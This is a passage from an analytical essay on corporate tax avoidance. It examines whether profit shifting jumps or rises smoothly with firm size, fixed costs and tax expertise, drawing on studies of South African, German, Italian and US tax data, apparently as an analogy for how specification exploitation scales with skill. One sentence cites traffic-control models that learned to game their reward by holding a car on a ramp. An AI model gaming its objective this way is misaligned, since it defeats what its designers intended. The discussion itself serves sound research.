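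Skill is also not the only thing that determines *c*. Gumpert and colleagues treat *c* as specific to each company because it depends on what the company does. A company with many hard-to-price patents, for example, can shift profit more easily. A drug company with mediocre tax lawyers could therefore have a lower *c* than a supermarket chain with excellent ones. A company that worries about its reputation will behave as if its *c* were higher, but this reflects its willingness to avoid tax rather than its skill.

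### Three kinds of jump

In the table, the company's tax avoidance jumps when its skill passes a threshold, as the discontinuity claim describes. To observe such a jump directly, researchers would have to follow one company while its skill improved and its stakes stayed the same.

A steep rise across companies is something else. If every company had the same *c* of 0.3 and the same fixed cost of $1 million, a graph of the share moved against profit would be a single step at $26.7 million. In reality, fixed costs differ. Suppose they are spread evenly between zero and $2 million among companies of each size:

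| Profit | Companies that move any | Average share of profit moved |
|---|---|---|
| $13.3 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| $26.7 million | 50% | 25% |
| $40 million | 75% | 37.5% |
| $53.3 million | 100% | 50% |

The average rises in a straight line, even though each company that starts avoiding tax goes from sheltering none of its profit to sheltering half of it at once. Individual companies can therefore jump while the average rises smoothly. A steep rise in the average does not prove that individual companies jumped, because the companies on either side of it may differ in other ways, such as how many patents they own.

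Avoidance can also change suddenly over time without any company becoming more skilled. If the rate gap widened from 15 to 20 points, the threshold size would fall from $26.7 million to $15 million, and every company between those sizes would have a reason to start. If instead an adviser began selling a standard structure that cut the fixed cost to $500,000, the threshold would fall from $26.7 million to $13.3 million. Legislatures can also create jumps by writing cliffs into the rules, where a small change in a company's circumstances causes a large change in its tax treatment.

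### Where the cost function comes from

Gumpert and colleagues credit the squared cost term to *Fiscal Paradise* (Hines and Rice, 1994), an early study of American companies in tax havens. The study found that haven affiliates accounted for more than 20% of US direct investment abroad but nearly a third of US companies' foreign profits. In 1982, the companies reported very high profit rates in the havens.

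Gumpert and colleagues add a fixed cost of setting up the haven affiliate to this cost function. In their version, companies can also deduct the variable cost from taxable profit in the high-tax country, which makes shifting cheaper. With a 15% tax rate in the high-tax country, no tax in the haven, and the same *c* and *F* as before, a company would move about 59% of its profit instead of half, and the threshold would be about $22.7 million.

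Part of the fixed cost of using a haven comes from the law. Germany taxes some passive income, such as interest, that German companies' subsidiaries earn in low-tax countries. To benefit fully from a haven, a company may therefore have to run an active business there. The net fixed cost is lower for a company that wants a business there anyway, and can be negative.

The squared cost term is convenient, but there is little evidence that the cost function has that particular shape. Wier and Reynolds (2018) write in *Big and 'Unprofitable'* that nobody has rigorously analyzed its shape. They point out that if the cost of moving another dollar depends only on the share already moved, large and small companies should move equal shares. Fixed costs would explain why larger companies moved a larger share in the South African tax returns they studied.

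### Evidence that starting is costly

If shifting profit had no fixed cost, nearly every multinational with profit in a high-tax country would do at least a little of it. *Multinational Firms and Tax Havens* (Gumpert, Hines and Schnitzer, 2016) reports that only 20.4% of German multinationals had any affiliate in a haven. *The Demand for Tax Haven Operations* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2006) reports that 59% of American companies with significant foreign operations had one in 1999, based on the companies' own reports to a US government survey. The German data include more small companies, which may explain part of the difference.

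Desai and colleagues also found that larger companies were more likely to have haven affiliates, especially if their foreign operations were large. By their simplest estimate, doubling a company's foreign sales outside havens raises the odds of having a haven affiliate by about 50%, while doubling the parent company's own sales raises them by about 12%. These correlations are consistent with a fixed cost of using havens, but they would also appear if larger companies were better at tax planning.

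A second test in the same study better separates stakes from skill. Companies grew at different rates partly because they had earlier invested in different countries, some of which boomed while others stagnated. A boom in a host country increases the profit a company could shift but does not improve its tax department. Desai and colleagues used these differences to predict each company's growth, then checked which companies opened or closed haven affiliates. One percent faster growth outside havens went with a 1.5 to 2% greater likelihood of opening a haven affiliate in the same region. The pattern held in Europe and the Americas but was not statistically significant in Asia and the Pacific.

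This is good evidence that scale affects avoidance when skill stays roughly constant, as the fixed-cost model predicts. It also makes any correlation between size and avoidance weaker evidence that avoidance grows with skill.

The gap in tax rates should matter too. Gumpert and colleagues found that German manufacturers facing a foreign tax rate one percentage point higher were 2.3% more likely to own a haven affiliate. The relationship was weaker for service companies, possibly because their income is harder to move.

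American companies showed the opposite pattern. Those in industries facing higher foreign tax rates were less likely to have haven affiliates. Desai and colleagues explain this by the US tax system of the time, which taxed foreign profit when a company brought it home and gave credit for foreign tax already paid. Companies that had paid little tax abroad had the most US tax to postpone, and havens helped them do so. Germany exempted nearly all foreign profit, so German companies provide a cleaner test of the model.

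Owning a haven affiliate is only a rough sign of profit shifting. In the German data, about 48% of manufacturers' haven affiliates were in Switzerland, where many companies have ordinary business. *Decomposing the Margins of Transfer Pricing* (Lassmann and Zoller-Rydzek, 2018), a Swiss study of prices in individual import transactions, found that a fixed cost makes companies less likely to manipulate transfer prices at all, and that more productive multinationals trade more but depart less from the arm's length price. Productivity is not the same as skill at tax planning, but this result is a reason not to assume that more capable companies distort prices more.

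### Companies that shift everything

The model also predicts that companies with a low enough *c* will move all their profit. *Tax Policy, Investment and Profit Shifting* (Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri, 2024) looks for this in the UK tax returns of foreign multinationals' subsidiaries. Of the subsidiaries whose accounts showed an operating profit, 25% reported no taxable profit. Some had legitimate reasons, such as past losses or investment allowances. But *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, also by Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri, reports that even after the researchers account for true losses, a substantial share of multinationals report zero taxable profit year after year.

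In a revised version of the paper, Bilicka and colleagues estimate that fixed costs average 1.5% of profit before shifting and variable costs average 3.1%. The invented numbers above are similar in size. A company with a *c* of 0.3 spends 3.75% of its profit on variable costs, and the $1 million fixed cost is 1.5% of profit for a company earning about $67 million.

However, in the 2024 model by Bilicka and colleagues, each multinational chooses its own fixed cost instead of paying a flat entry fee. The cost is an investment in the company's ability to avoid tax, and it lowers the variable cost for all its subsidiaries. The price of this ability differs between companies. When Bilicka and colleagues vary the price in simulations, companies that can buy a little capability begin by shifting a little profit, so the share of profit moved has kinks, where its slope changes, but no jumps.

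The case for sudden avoidance therefore depends on whether a company must pay the full cost of starting upfront. It must if it needs a subsidiary in a tax haven and a legal opinion before it can shift any profit, but a company that already has subsidiaries in several low-tax countries can start by adjusting a few invoices.

### Responses to the tax rate

Fixed costs also imply that profit shifting should rise more than proportionally with the gap in tax rates. In the worked example, widening the gap from 10 to 20 points doubles the share of its profit that each shifting company moves, from a third to two thirds. It also lowers the profit threshold for shifting from $60 million to $15 million, so more companies start shifting.

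Studies that look for such a pattern find one. Most earlier research had assumed that a one-point change in the tax rate has the same percentage effect on reported profit at every tax rate. *Profit shifting of U.S. multinationals* (Dowd, Landefeld and Moore, 2017) drops that assumption and, using US tax returns from 2002 to 2012, finds that it leads to underestimates of shifting to low-tax countries. *Assessing Profit Shifting Using Country-by-Country Reports* uses filings in which multinationals list their profits country by country. Compared with earlier research, it estimates that the response of profits to tax rates is eight times as large in the countries with the lowest taxes and 60% weaker between countries with smaller differences in tax rates.

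Leaving out companies that report no taxable profit, as many studies do, lowers the estimated response to tax rates. Bilicka and colleagues calculate that a one-percentage-point rise in the UK tax rate reduces reported profit by 2.4%. The estimate is 1.3% without these companies, because it then misses those that start or stop moving all their profit.

These curved responses fit the fixed-cost model, but they could also arise if havens offer secrecy or custom-made legal structures that lower the variable cost. All these studies compare different tax rates, which change how much a company gains from avoidance. None shows a company of constant size starting to avoid tax as its skill improves.

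### What the model leaves out

The model treats skill as given, but companies buy it, and a large multinational has more reason to hire a tax team because it can spread the cost over many subsidiaries. This links *P* and *c*, which makes it even harder to tell whether large companies avoid more tax because they have more at stake or because they are better at avoiding it.

It also covers only one year. If a company pays the $1 million once and uses the structure for five years, the threshold falls from $26.7 million of annual profit to about $5.3 million, ignoring interest. After paying, the company has little reason to dismantle the structure if the rate gap narrows, so avoidance could start suddenly but decline slowly.

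Profit before shifting can also change. Bilicka and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point tax rise reduces investment by 0.8% at multinationals that shift profit aggressively and by 1.8% at companies that do not shift. Profit shifting can therefore make a company larger, which is another reason to be careful with correlations between size and avoidance. Tax authorities don't react in the model, but real ones may look harder at a company that suddenly reports half its usual profit.

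The model's largest omission is the discovery of new structures. It assumes that a company already knows every structure it could use and only has to decide whether each is worth the cost. Finding a new structure could cause a jump in avoidance even if the structure cost nothing to set up. The larger traffic models that Pan and colleagues trained could leave a car waiting on the ramp without setting anything up first, so a fixed cost cannot be the only cause of sudden exploitation.

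## How avoidance varies with firm size

If starting to shift profit costs a fixed sum, large companies should shift a larger share of their profit than small ones. Wier and Reynolds looked for this pattern in the tax returns of all foreign-owned companies in South Africa from 2010 to 2014. In 2014 there were just over 2,000 of these companies, and about a fifth had a parent company in a tax haven. South Africa taxed corporate profit at 28%, 13 percentage points more than nearby Mauritius, so moving profit to a parent in a haven could save a lot of tax.

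### South African companies with haven parents

Nobody can observe what a company would have reported if it had shifted nothing, so Wier and Reynolds estimated this from similar companies. They fitted an equation to the tax returns:

log(taxable profit) = β₁ log(fixed assets) + β₂ log(wage bill) + β₃ (parent in a haven) + industry-year effect + error

The third variable is 1 for companies with a parent in a haven and 0 for the rest. β₃ measures how the profits of haven-owned companies differ from those of other foreign-owned companies with the same industry, year, assets and wage bill. If nobody shifted profit, the parent's location should not affect reported profit, and β₃ should be about zero. Over the whole sample, companies with haven parents reported about 34% less taxable profit than comparable companies.

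Wier and Reynolds then sorted the companies by wage bill into deciles, ten groups with the same number of companies in each, and estimated β₃ separately for each decile. An estimate is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero.

| Companies, by wage bill | Estimated shortfall in taxable profit |
|---|---|
| Smallest half (deciles 1 to 5) | No significant shortfall in any decile |
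| Largest half (deciles 6 to 10) | More than 40%, and significant, in four of the five deciles |
| Largest tenth (decile 10) | 78% |

The gap in taxable profits between large companies with and without parents in tax havens is visible even without a regression. Among the largest 2% of companies, those with haven parents had 72% lower taxable profits than the others, although their wage bills and turnover were 6% higher and they had 22% more fixed assets.

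The largest 10% of foreign-owned companies account for 98% of the estimated tax loss, but they also report about 80% of the group's taxable income. They would therefore account for roughly 80% of the loss even if companies of every size shifted the same share of their income. Only the increase from 80% to 98% reflects more intensive shifting by large companies.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the top decile. If a company hides a share *b* of its true profit, the hidden profit is *b*/(1 − *b*) times what it reports. That is half of reported profit when *b* is a third, but four times when *b* is 80%. Wier and Reynolds estimated the loss at 53% of the tax that haven-owned companies were paying when they applied the average shortfall to every company, and at 286% when they let the shortfall differ between deciles.

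These loss figures may be too high, because Wier and Reynolds read the coefficients in a logarithmic equation directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small coefficients. If 0.78 is the raw coefficient for the top decile, the shortfall is 54%, since e^−0.78 is about 0.46. The hidden profit would then be about 1.2 times reported profit instead of 3.5 times. Large companies would still account for most of the loss.

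In the journal version of the study, *The Dominant Role of Large Firms in Profit Shifting*, Wier and Erasmus (2023) also conclude that a few very large companies do most of the shifting. They warn that an OECD estimate may understate profit shifting by 40% because it gives every subsidiary equal weight. The calculation uses an international database of company accounts. In the 2018 version, the smallest 35% of subsidiaries showed essentially no response to tax rates, while the largest 5% responded about one and a half times as strongly as the average. The response rose more steeply with size when Wier and Reynolds sorted subsidiaries by the size of the whole multinational group. In the largest fifth of groups, it was 1.4 to 3.7 times the average.

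### A threshold or a steep slope

The South African estimates show no measurable profit shifting among the smaller half of firms and large shortfalls among the larger half, a pattern that could easily be mistaken for a threshold. They don't establish that among multinationals "the majority will not shift any profits", as the IGC (2024), a development research center, says in its summary of the evidence.

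An estimate can be statistically insignificant even when the true value is not zero. In 2014, only 234 companies with haven parents reported a positive taxable profit, or about 23 per decile if they were spread evenly. The regression pools five years of returns, but many of the same companies appear in each year. A real shortfall of 10 or 20% could easily go undetected in groups this small. But Wier and Reynolds add that the estimates for the smaller half were also economically insignificant, which is better evidence of little shifting than statistical insignificance alone.

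The regression also leaves out companies with no taxable profit, which may shift the most, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. In 2014 this removed 38% of the haven-owned companies and 30% of the others. Wier and Reynolds repeated the analysis with a formula that keeps these companies, and the estimated response to tax rose in every decile. The differences between large and small companies remained, but the result suggests that the main estimates miss some shifting by small companies.

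Two neighboring deciles may not differ even if only the larger one has a significant shortfall. Suppose the estimated shortfall is 10% in decile 5 and 45% in decile 6, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 20 points. Only the second estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 35 points with a standard error of about 28, which could well be chance. To find a threshold, researchers would have to test the change from one decile to the next rather than count which deciles have a significant shortfall.

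Grouping companies into deciles also distorts the shape of the relationship because it hides how much they differ in size. The largest tenth includes companies many times the size of those just below it, so a relationship that rises smoothly with size can look like a jump in the last decile.

*The Distribution of Profit Shifting* (Clifford, Miethe and Semelet, 2025) uses central bank records of German multinationals' foreign subsidiaries. It compares profit per employee in haven and non-haven subsidiaries of similar size that belong to corporate groups of similar size, and treats the difference as shifted profit. It estimates that German multinationals shifted €19 billion to havens in 2022.

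| Decile of group turnover | Average profit shifted per group |
|---|---|
| 4 | €0.9 million |
| 7 | €1.7 million |
| 9 | €10 million |
| 10 | More than €100 million |

The amount grows more than tenfold between the last two deciles, but the amount per employee only doubles, so most of the increase is due to the groups being bigger. As a check, Clifford and colleagues removed the real havens from the data and treated randomly chosen countries as havens. The resulting estimates for the top decile were small and showed no trend with group size.

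The use of havens also rises with firm size, without an obvious break. Among the smaller half of groups, between a quarter and a half have a haven subsidiary. The share reaches about three quarters around €750 million of turnover, where the global minimum tax begins to apply, and nearly 100% among the largest groups. Groups start using havens at widely different sizes, as one would expect if their fixed costs differed.

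Clifford and colleagues also provide some evidence of jumps within individual companies. They compared 200 groups that opened their first haven subsidiary with 1,068 groups that expanded into a new country that was not a haven. The first set of groups' existing subsidiaries outside havens had been paying tax equal to about 8% of turnover. After the haven subsidiary opened, that figure fell by up to 2.8 percentage points, or about 35%, relative to the comparison groups. Starting to use a haven therefore seems to cut a company's tax bill substantially within a few years. But the study does not show that the groups started because their skill had improved.

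In *Detecting Profit Shifting in Administrative Data*, Abagna, Palanský and Davies (2026) used South African tax and customs records to flag companies whose profits were persistently far below the industry average and that had another warning sign, such as heavy trade with tax havens. Fewer than 1% of multinationals met both conditions, and 44 companies accounted for 63.5% of the revenue at risk.

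This confirms that the money is concentrated, but it is weak evidence that the other 99% shift nothing. A company counted as unusually unprofitable only if its profit was at least two standard deviations below its industry's average, so one that shifted moderate amounts would not qualify. The ranking that put the 44 companies at the top also depended partly on estimated tax loss, which tends to be larger for larger companies.

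### Effective tax rates and firm size

Accounting researchers have studied how company size relates to tax for decades, usually by comparing effective tax rates, and they have two opposing theories. According to the *political-cost theory*, large companies pay higher rates because they attract attention from politicians, regulators and the press. According to the *political-power theory*, they pay lower rates because they have the resources to influence tax law and plan around it.

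Neither theory isolates the effect of skill. Public attention can make a company less willing to avoid tax even if it has excellent lawyers. Political power includes both tax planning and lobbying, and lobbying changes the rules instead of exploiting a gap in them. Lobbying appears to matter in the United States, where Arayavechkit, Saffie and Shin (2018) found that companies that lobby are larger and have lower effective tax rates than other companies. But they are also more capital-intensive, which may lower their tax rates too, because tax law often favors investment in equipment.

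In *Taxes and firm size*, Belz, von Hagen and Steffens (2019) tried to settle the matter with a meta-regression, which treats the results of earlier studies as data and tests what explains the differences between them. The 56 studies they examined showed no clear tendency toward either theory, though the American results, analyzed separately, supported the political-cost theory. National culture, transparency and corruption helped explain how tax rates varied with firm size across countries. The researchers also found signs that tax planning affects the relationship between size and tax rates, but because that relationship also depends on a country's level of corruption, it cannot be a simple measure of companies' skill.

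Other American studies contradict that result. Hager and Baines, in *The Tax Advantage of Big Business*, report that large nonfinancial corporations have had lower worldwide effective tax rates than smaller ones since the mid-1980s, which they connect to large corporations' growing power. According to Fordham's *Danielle Green compares taxes and firm size*, Green and a co-author found in 40 years of published tax-return data that the corporate tax burden had become roughly proportional to size, with only a slight advantage for larger companies.

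*Effective Tax Rates and Firm Size* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence, using corporate tax returns from 13 developing countries, including Ethiopia and Mexico. It defines a company's effective rate as its tax divided by its profit after ordinary business costs. In every country, effective rates rose with firm size up to the eighth or ninth decile. They then fell among the largest companies in nine of the countries and leveled off in the other four. On average, the largest 1% of companies paid a rate 2.5 percentage points lower than the rest of the top decile. A later version, *Effective Tax Rates, Firm Size and the Global Minimum Tax* (2024), covers 16 countries and finds a difference of 2.2 points.

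This hump may explain some of the conflict between earlier studies. A study that covers all companies and fits a single straight line could find that rates rise with size, because most companies are on the rising side of the hump. A study limited to large corporations in the same country could find that they fall.

### Why the findings differ

Bachas and colleagues' tax rates are not comparable with the South African estimates, because their measure leaves out profit that a company has already moved abroad. In the earlier invoice example, the larger invoice cut affiliate A's reported profit from $9 million to $5 million and its tax by $1 million, but A still paid 25% of the profit it reported. A country's largest companies could therefore shift most of their profit abroad and still appear to pay the full rate. A worldwide effective rate would show the saving, because it also counts the profit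 that the group reports elsewhere.

The measure includes tax reductions that legislators intended. Bachas and colleagues added possible explanations for the 2.5-point drop at the top to a regression. Tax credits alone reduced the drop by 40%. Company characteristics such as industry, location and age reduced it by about a third, while exempt income and rules on the timing of tax each reduced it by about 15%. All the explanations together accounted for 83% of the drop.

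Most of the provisions aim to attract foreign investment, create jobs or develop particular regions, often through special economic zones where companies pay less tax. In Costa Rica, the tax breaks for these zones cost 0.95% of GDP. A company that opens a factory in a zone to get the tax break is probably doing what the government wanted. The remaining 17% of the drop is only about 0.4 percentage points, and it may not be exploitation either, because the regression recorded whether a company used each provision but not how much it claimed.

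American evidence also suggests that effective tax rates mostly reflect factors other than the exploitation of loopholes. *Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2026) compared 31 variables that earlier research had linked to avoidance and found that investment and operating results mattered most in explaining differences in effective rates. If large companies invest more, they can have lower rates without being better at finding loopholes.

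Losses can also make measured tax rates misleading. Suppose a small company loses $10 million in one year and earns $10 million in the next. If the law lets it deduct the earlier loss, it owes no tax in either year. A researcher who drops the loss year sees a profitable company with a tax rate of zero, which looks like extreme avoidance even though the company made no net profit over the two years.

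Small companies make losses more often, so the treatment of losses can change the apparent effect of size. Bachas and colleagues first gave loss-making companies a tax rate of zero, which pulled down the average for small companies. When they restricted the sample to profitable companies and allowed for reduced statutory rates, the average tax rate was flat from the first to the ninth size decile in 10 of the 13 countries. Much of the rising side of the hump therefore comes from losses and reduced statutory rates, not from large companies being too visible to avoid tax.

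Gaertner, Glover and Levine's *A Re-Examination of Firm Size and Taxes* (*Management Science*, May 2026) draws on research about how tax systems treat losses. *The Asymmetric Tax Consequences of Foreign Tax Haven Use* finds that, from 1995 to 2024, haven use was associated with lower total tax expense in profitable years. In loss years, the normal link between a company's income and its tax expense nearly disappears, so a study that combines profitable and loss years can misjudge how much tax companies save by using havens.

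The estimated shortfall also depends on how companies are weighted. Most studies count every company equally, which describes the typical company. When Wier and Reynolds weighted companies by their wage bills, their estimate rose from about 34% to 58%. Both estimates are valid, but a treasury that wants to know how much revenue it is losing needs one that gives large companies more weight. A single average with either weighting does little to show whether exploitation grows with skill, because that requires comparing less skilled companies with more skilled ones.

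### Size as a measure of skill

The profit-shifting studies are more relevant here than the investment-credit studies, because shifting profit is much closer to exploiting a specification gap than claiming a credit is. They give good evidence that larger companies shift a larger share of their profit. But Wier and Reynolds leave the cause open, and skill is only one possibility.

The most obvious alternative to skill is that larger firms avoid more tax because they have more to gain. Avoidance rises more steeply with the size of the whole group than with the size of the subsidiary, which fits a fixed cost that a multinational pays once for the whole group. For example, it can move its patents to a haven and then charge every subsidiary for using them. But the same pattern would appear if large groups had better tax departments.

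Large companies may also have better opportunities to shift profits. Resource extraction companies made up 2% of the foreign-owned companies in South Africa but accounted for 28% of the difference in profitability between haven-owned companies and the rest. Swiss-owned companies accounted for half of it. Ten companies produced half of the total difference, so a few businesses whose profits are unusually easy to move could strongly influence the result for the top decile. The regression compares companies within the same industry, but two mining companies can still differ in what they sell and to whom.

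A company may also be large partly because it was good at avoiding tax in the past. In an economic model by Glover and Levine (2023), avoidance and investment reinforce each other, which helps large companies most.

The German figures suggest a limit on how much skill could explain. The average group in the top decile shifts more than ten times as much profit as the average group in the ninth, but only twice as much per employee. The remaining factor of five or more comes from its larger workforce. Even if skill explained the whole increase per employee, it would account for only a doubling. This limit is rough because large companies also face more scrutiny, which could make them more cautious and hide part of the effect of skill.

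The largest companies shifted a greater share of their profit than small ones did, which is consistent with the growth claim. If they had not, despite having more money at stake and more to spend on expertise, it would have been hard to argue that skill makes much difference. But the fixed-cost model also predicts that larger companies will shift a greater share, even if all companies are equally skilled.

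## Expert advisers, in-house tax departments and complex rules

Larger companies tend to have both more tax expertise and more to gain from avoiding tax, so comparing companies by size makes it hard to separate the two effects. When a company replaces its accountant or hires a new tax manager, its expertise can change while its earnings and the countries it operates in usually stay about the same. If its tax bill then falls, the reason is unlikely to be that it had more to gain.

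But companies choose their experts, and those that hire tax specialists may already be more willing to avoid tax. Studies of tax experts differ greatly in how well they deal with this selection problem.

### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

Experts do not always lower tax bills. In *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance*, Klepper, Mazur and Nagin (1991) argue that tax preparers, the professionals who complete other people's tax returns, enforce clear rules and exploit ambiguous ones. A good preparer will know when the law plainly requires a client to report some income, and may insist on it, but will also know which favorable readings of an unclear law the tax office is likely to accept.

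If they are right, a client's total tax bill may not show what the expert did. Suppose a preparer persuades a shop owner to report $5,000 of cash sales that the owner would have left out, then finds a debatable deduction of $5,000. The owner's taxable income ends up the same, but evasion has fallen and avoidance has risen. The growth claim does not cover evasion, so only the deduction matters for it.

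Knowledge of the tax code also helps people use reliefs as the legislature intended. Craig and Slemrod, in *Tax knowledge and tax manipulation*, model taxpayers who only partly understand a complex tax system. In their model, learning a strategy for paying less tax, legitimate or not, is mathematically equivalent to learning about tax rates. Better knowledge may improve taxpayers' decisions, but it also affects government revenue. A study that finds experts cutting tax bills may therefore have measured exploitation, sensible planning or both.

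### Clients choose their experts

The simplest studies compare companies that use different experts. *The Role of Auditors, Non-Auditors, and Internal Tax Departments in Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (Klassen, Lisowsky and Mescall, 2016) found that American companies that prepared their own tax returns, or hired an outside firm other than their financial auditor, took more aggressive tax positions than companies whose auditor prepared the returns.

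This is weak evidence about skill. A company that wants to take aggressive positions may avoid giving the tax work to its auditor, who also has to approve its accounts. The same large accounting firm can be one company's auditor and another's outside tax preparer, so the difference may reflect incentives more than ability.

Tax authorities can also complicate such comparisons, because they may audit professionals' clients differently from other taxpayers. Reinganum and Wilde (1991), in *Equilibrium Enforcement and Compliance in the Presence of Tax Practitioners*, analyze a model of taxpayers, practitioners and the tax authority. In one case, taxpayers prefer to use a practitioner, and practitioner use goes with lower compliance and higher audit rates. A correlation between professional help and low compliance can therefore reflect the incentives of all three parties rather than practitioners'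 skill at finding gaps.

Italian tax records show how strongly clients sort themselves. In *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2020) studied about 4.7 million sole proprietors from 2007 to 2013, nearly all of whom used an accountant. They measured evasion by the income that auditors found missing from tax returns. The researchers had the same registry data that the Italian Revenue Agency uses to select returns for audit, so they could treat the audits as close to random among taxpayers who looked alike to the agency.

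Taxpayers evaded more when their accountant's other clients evaded more. A typical difference between accountants (one standard deviation) went with about 8% more evasion than average. Battaglini and colleagues then repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time assigning taxpayers a random accountant from the same province who also had clients in their sector. The correlation was statistically significant in only 0.4% of these trials, so local habits alone do not explain it.

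At least part of the correlation between accountants and their clients' evasion seems to come from what the clients wanted, not from accountants teaching them to evade. When taxpayers changed accountants, those who left an accountant with many clients who evaded tended to move to another with many such clients. The same was true of the roughly 206,000 switches that taxpayers had to make because their accountant had closed.

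Battaglini and colleagues use this pattern to reject the idea that bad accountants simply make mistakes for all their clients. This argument is inconclusive because a client who always hires the cheapest accountant could repeatedly end up with careless ones. Either way, a plain comparison between the clients of different accountants would mix the accountants' effect with the clients' preferences.

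### Accountants pass on news of audits

In the same Italian data, one effect of professional advice was to raise compliance. In the year after an audit, the audited taxpayer's reported income rose by about 7.5%. When the agency audited at least one other client of the same accountant, a taxpayer's reported income rose by 1.5%. Audits of similar people with different accountants had no such effect, so accountants apparently passed on the news. The response was larger when the audited client was in the same sector or of a similar age.

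The effect per person is small, but an accountant has about 31 of these clients on average. By the most conservative estimate, an audit raises reported income by a cumulative 11.9% over three years for the audited taxpayer and by 2% for the accountant's other clients. Average income is about €29,300 for audited taxpayers and €18,600 for taxpayers overall, so the audited person reports roughly €3,500 more and the other 30 clients together report roughly €11,200 more.

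These results fit the part of Klepper and colleagues' argument that says experts help enforce the rules, since accountants seem to inform their clients about enforcement. They provide little evidence on whether exploitation grows with skill, because hiding income is evasion rather than avoidance. An expert's knowledge of the tax authority could reduce evasion even if their knowledge of the law increased avoidance.

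### Tax staff who change employers

Barrios and Gallemore (2021), in *Tax Planning Knowledge Diffusion via the Labor Market*, come closer to measuring the effect of skill on avoidance. Using LinkedIn résumés, they identified 1,083 people who moved from one large American company's tax department to another's between 1998 and 2015. They measured tax planning by the effective tax rate, calculated as tax paid in cash divided by profit excluding unusual items. They called a person's old employer "tax aggressive" if its five-year rate was in the lowest quarter of the sample. These employers' rates averaged about 9%.

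After a company hired someone from one of these low-tax employers, its tax rate fell by about two percentage points more than other companies' rates did. For a company with $500 million of pretax profit, that would save about $10 million a year. The drop became clear only in the second year after the hire, which would make sense if new employees need time to make changes.

Companies that hire tax staff may differ from companies that don't, so Barrios and Gallemore also compared hiring companies only with each other. Tax rates at companies that hired from low-tax employers still fell by 2.1 percentage points (standard error 0.9) relative to rates at those that hired from elsewhere. Before the hires, tax rates at companies that hired from low-tax employers had moved much like those at other companies. The hires did not coincide with changes in profitability, research spending or investment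 in equipment, which makes a broader reorganization a less likely explanation.

The remaining problem is that companies decide whom to hire. A company whose board has just demanded a lower tax bill might recruit from a low-tax competitor and hire outside consultants in the same year. The consultants could then have caused the lower rate, and none of these checks would detect the board's decision.

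If the new employees' knowledge caused the fall, it should be larger where that knowledge was more useful. The estimates mostly follow this pattern:

| Comparison | Change in tax rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hired as a director, or into a lower position | −5.7, or −0.9 |
| More tax experience than the median, or less | −3.4, or −0.5 |
| Hired by the smallest third of companies, or the largest third | −4.0, or −0.8 |
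| Old and new employer in the same sector, or in different ones | −4.7, or −1.4 |
| Similar share of foreign income at both employers, or different | −5.4, or −0.1 |

Most of these differences are uncertain. For example, the 3.2-point difference between small and large companies has a standard error of about 2, if the estimates are independent. The difference for foreign income is clearer, at 5.3 points with a standard error of about 1.8. A tax manager who has learned to set a multinational's internal prices is apparently less useful to a company that operates only in its home country.

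Barrios and Gallemore also cite Jiang, Robinson and Wang (2020), who found that hiring former IRS employees does not change a company's tax planning on average. Former IRS employees should know the rules and how the IRS enforces them, but they may lack practical experience running a company's tax affairs. The claim that exploitation grows with "skill" in general may therefore be too vague to test, because someone can be expert in one part of the tax system and only average in another.

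Moves by chief executives and chief financial officers seemed to have no such effect, but this evidence is much weaker. There were only 249 moves, and the estimate was a rise of 3.1 points with a standard error of 3.4, which is compatible with a real fall of two points.

The study is fairly good evidence that expertise lowers tax bills, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from exploiting gaps. For example, a new employee may have lowered the bill just by noticing that the company was not claiming all of its research credit.

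### Refunds that companies leave unclaimed

*The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) deals with selection best, but the outcome it measures is one the legislature wanted. From 1998 to 2011, an American company that made a loss could usually either *carry the loss back*, deducting it from the profits of earlier years and getting a refund of tax already paid, or *carry the loss forward*, deducting it from future profits.

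Suppose a company loses $100 after paying tax at 35% on at least that much profit in the past two years. It expects its next profit, which the loss could offset, in two years. Carrying the loss back gives it $35 now. Carrying it forward saves the same $35 two years later, which is worth $30.60 today at an interest rate of 7%. If the company carries the loss forward but fails before it earns another profit, it never gets the money.

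Zwick examined about 1.2 million cases in which a company could have claimed a refund of at least $1,000. Companies claimed it in only 37% of them.

| Company size, by percentile of sales | Average refund available | Share of refunds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $4,900 | 31% |
| 41 to 50 | $11,000 | 36% |
| 81 to 90 | $65,000 | 44% |
| 97 to 98 | $580,000 | 46% |
| Top 0.1% | $143 million | 52% |

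A fixed cost of claiming does not explain these figures well. Zwick estimates that the paperwork cost most small and medium-sized companies between $40 and $3,000, yet companies of this size left about half of all refunds above $10,000 unclaimed. Many probably did not know they could claim a refund. A company could tick a box on its tax return to give up its refund, but only 30% of the companies that claimed nothing had done so. The fixed-cost model of profit shifting left out this obstacle of discovery.

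To find out whether experts made a difference, Zwick compared the choices that 62,431 companies made in their last eligible year before changing preparers with those they made in their first eligible year after. Comparing each company with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as how much an owner cares about tax.

Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund than preparers without a professional license, and attorneys were 4.7 points more likely. Preparers whose other clients were large also claimed more often. On Zwick's combined measure of sophistication, moving from a preparer near the bottom of the range to one near the top raised the chance of a claim by about 13.5 points.

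A company might still change preparers because it has hired a better manager, who would have claimed the refund anyway. Zwick therefore looked separately at 4,912 switches in which the old preparer had died or moved at least 75 miles away, and used the estimates from all the switches to predict how much each of these would affect claims. The coefficient was 0.94, with a standard error of 0.19, where 1 would mean that the predictions were right on average.

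These companies still chose their next preparer, as Zwick acknowledges. If a preparer's death led an owner to take tax more seriously, the owner might both hire a better preparer and ask about refunds. But the problem is narrower than in the study of tax staff, where the company decided when to hire as well as whom.

The measures of sophistication may also reflect preparers' willingness to claim the refund, as well as their skill. Zwick notes that unlicensed preparers might know about the refund but be lazy or afraid that a claim will lead to an audit. In most cases, federal rules bar preparers from charging a share of the tax they save their clients, so they gain little directly from the extra work.

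Even if skill explained the whole effect, these preparers were not exploiting a gap. Congress created the refund and twice extended it during recessions to get cash to struggling companies. Better preparers helped the policy achieve its purpose, much as the stronger coding models in SpecBench passed more of the hidden tests. The result supports one premise of the growth claim, that skilled people find more of what a set of rules allows, but it does not show that they make more use of what the designers failed to foresee.

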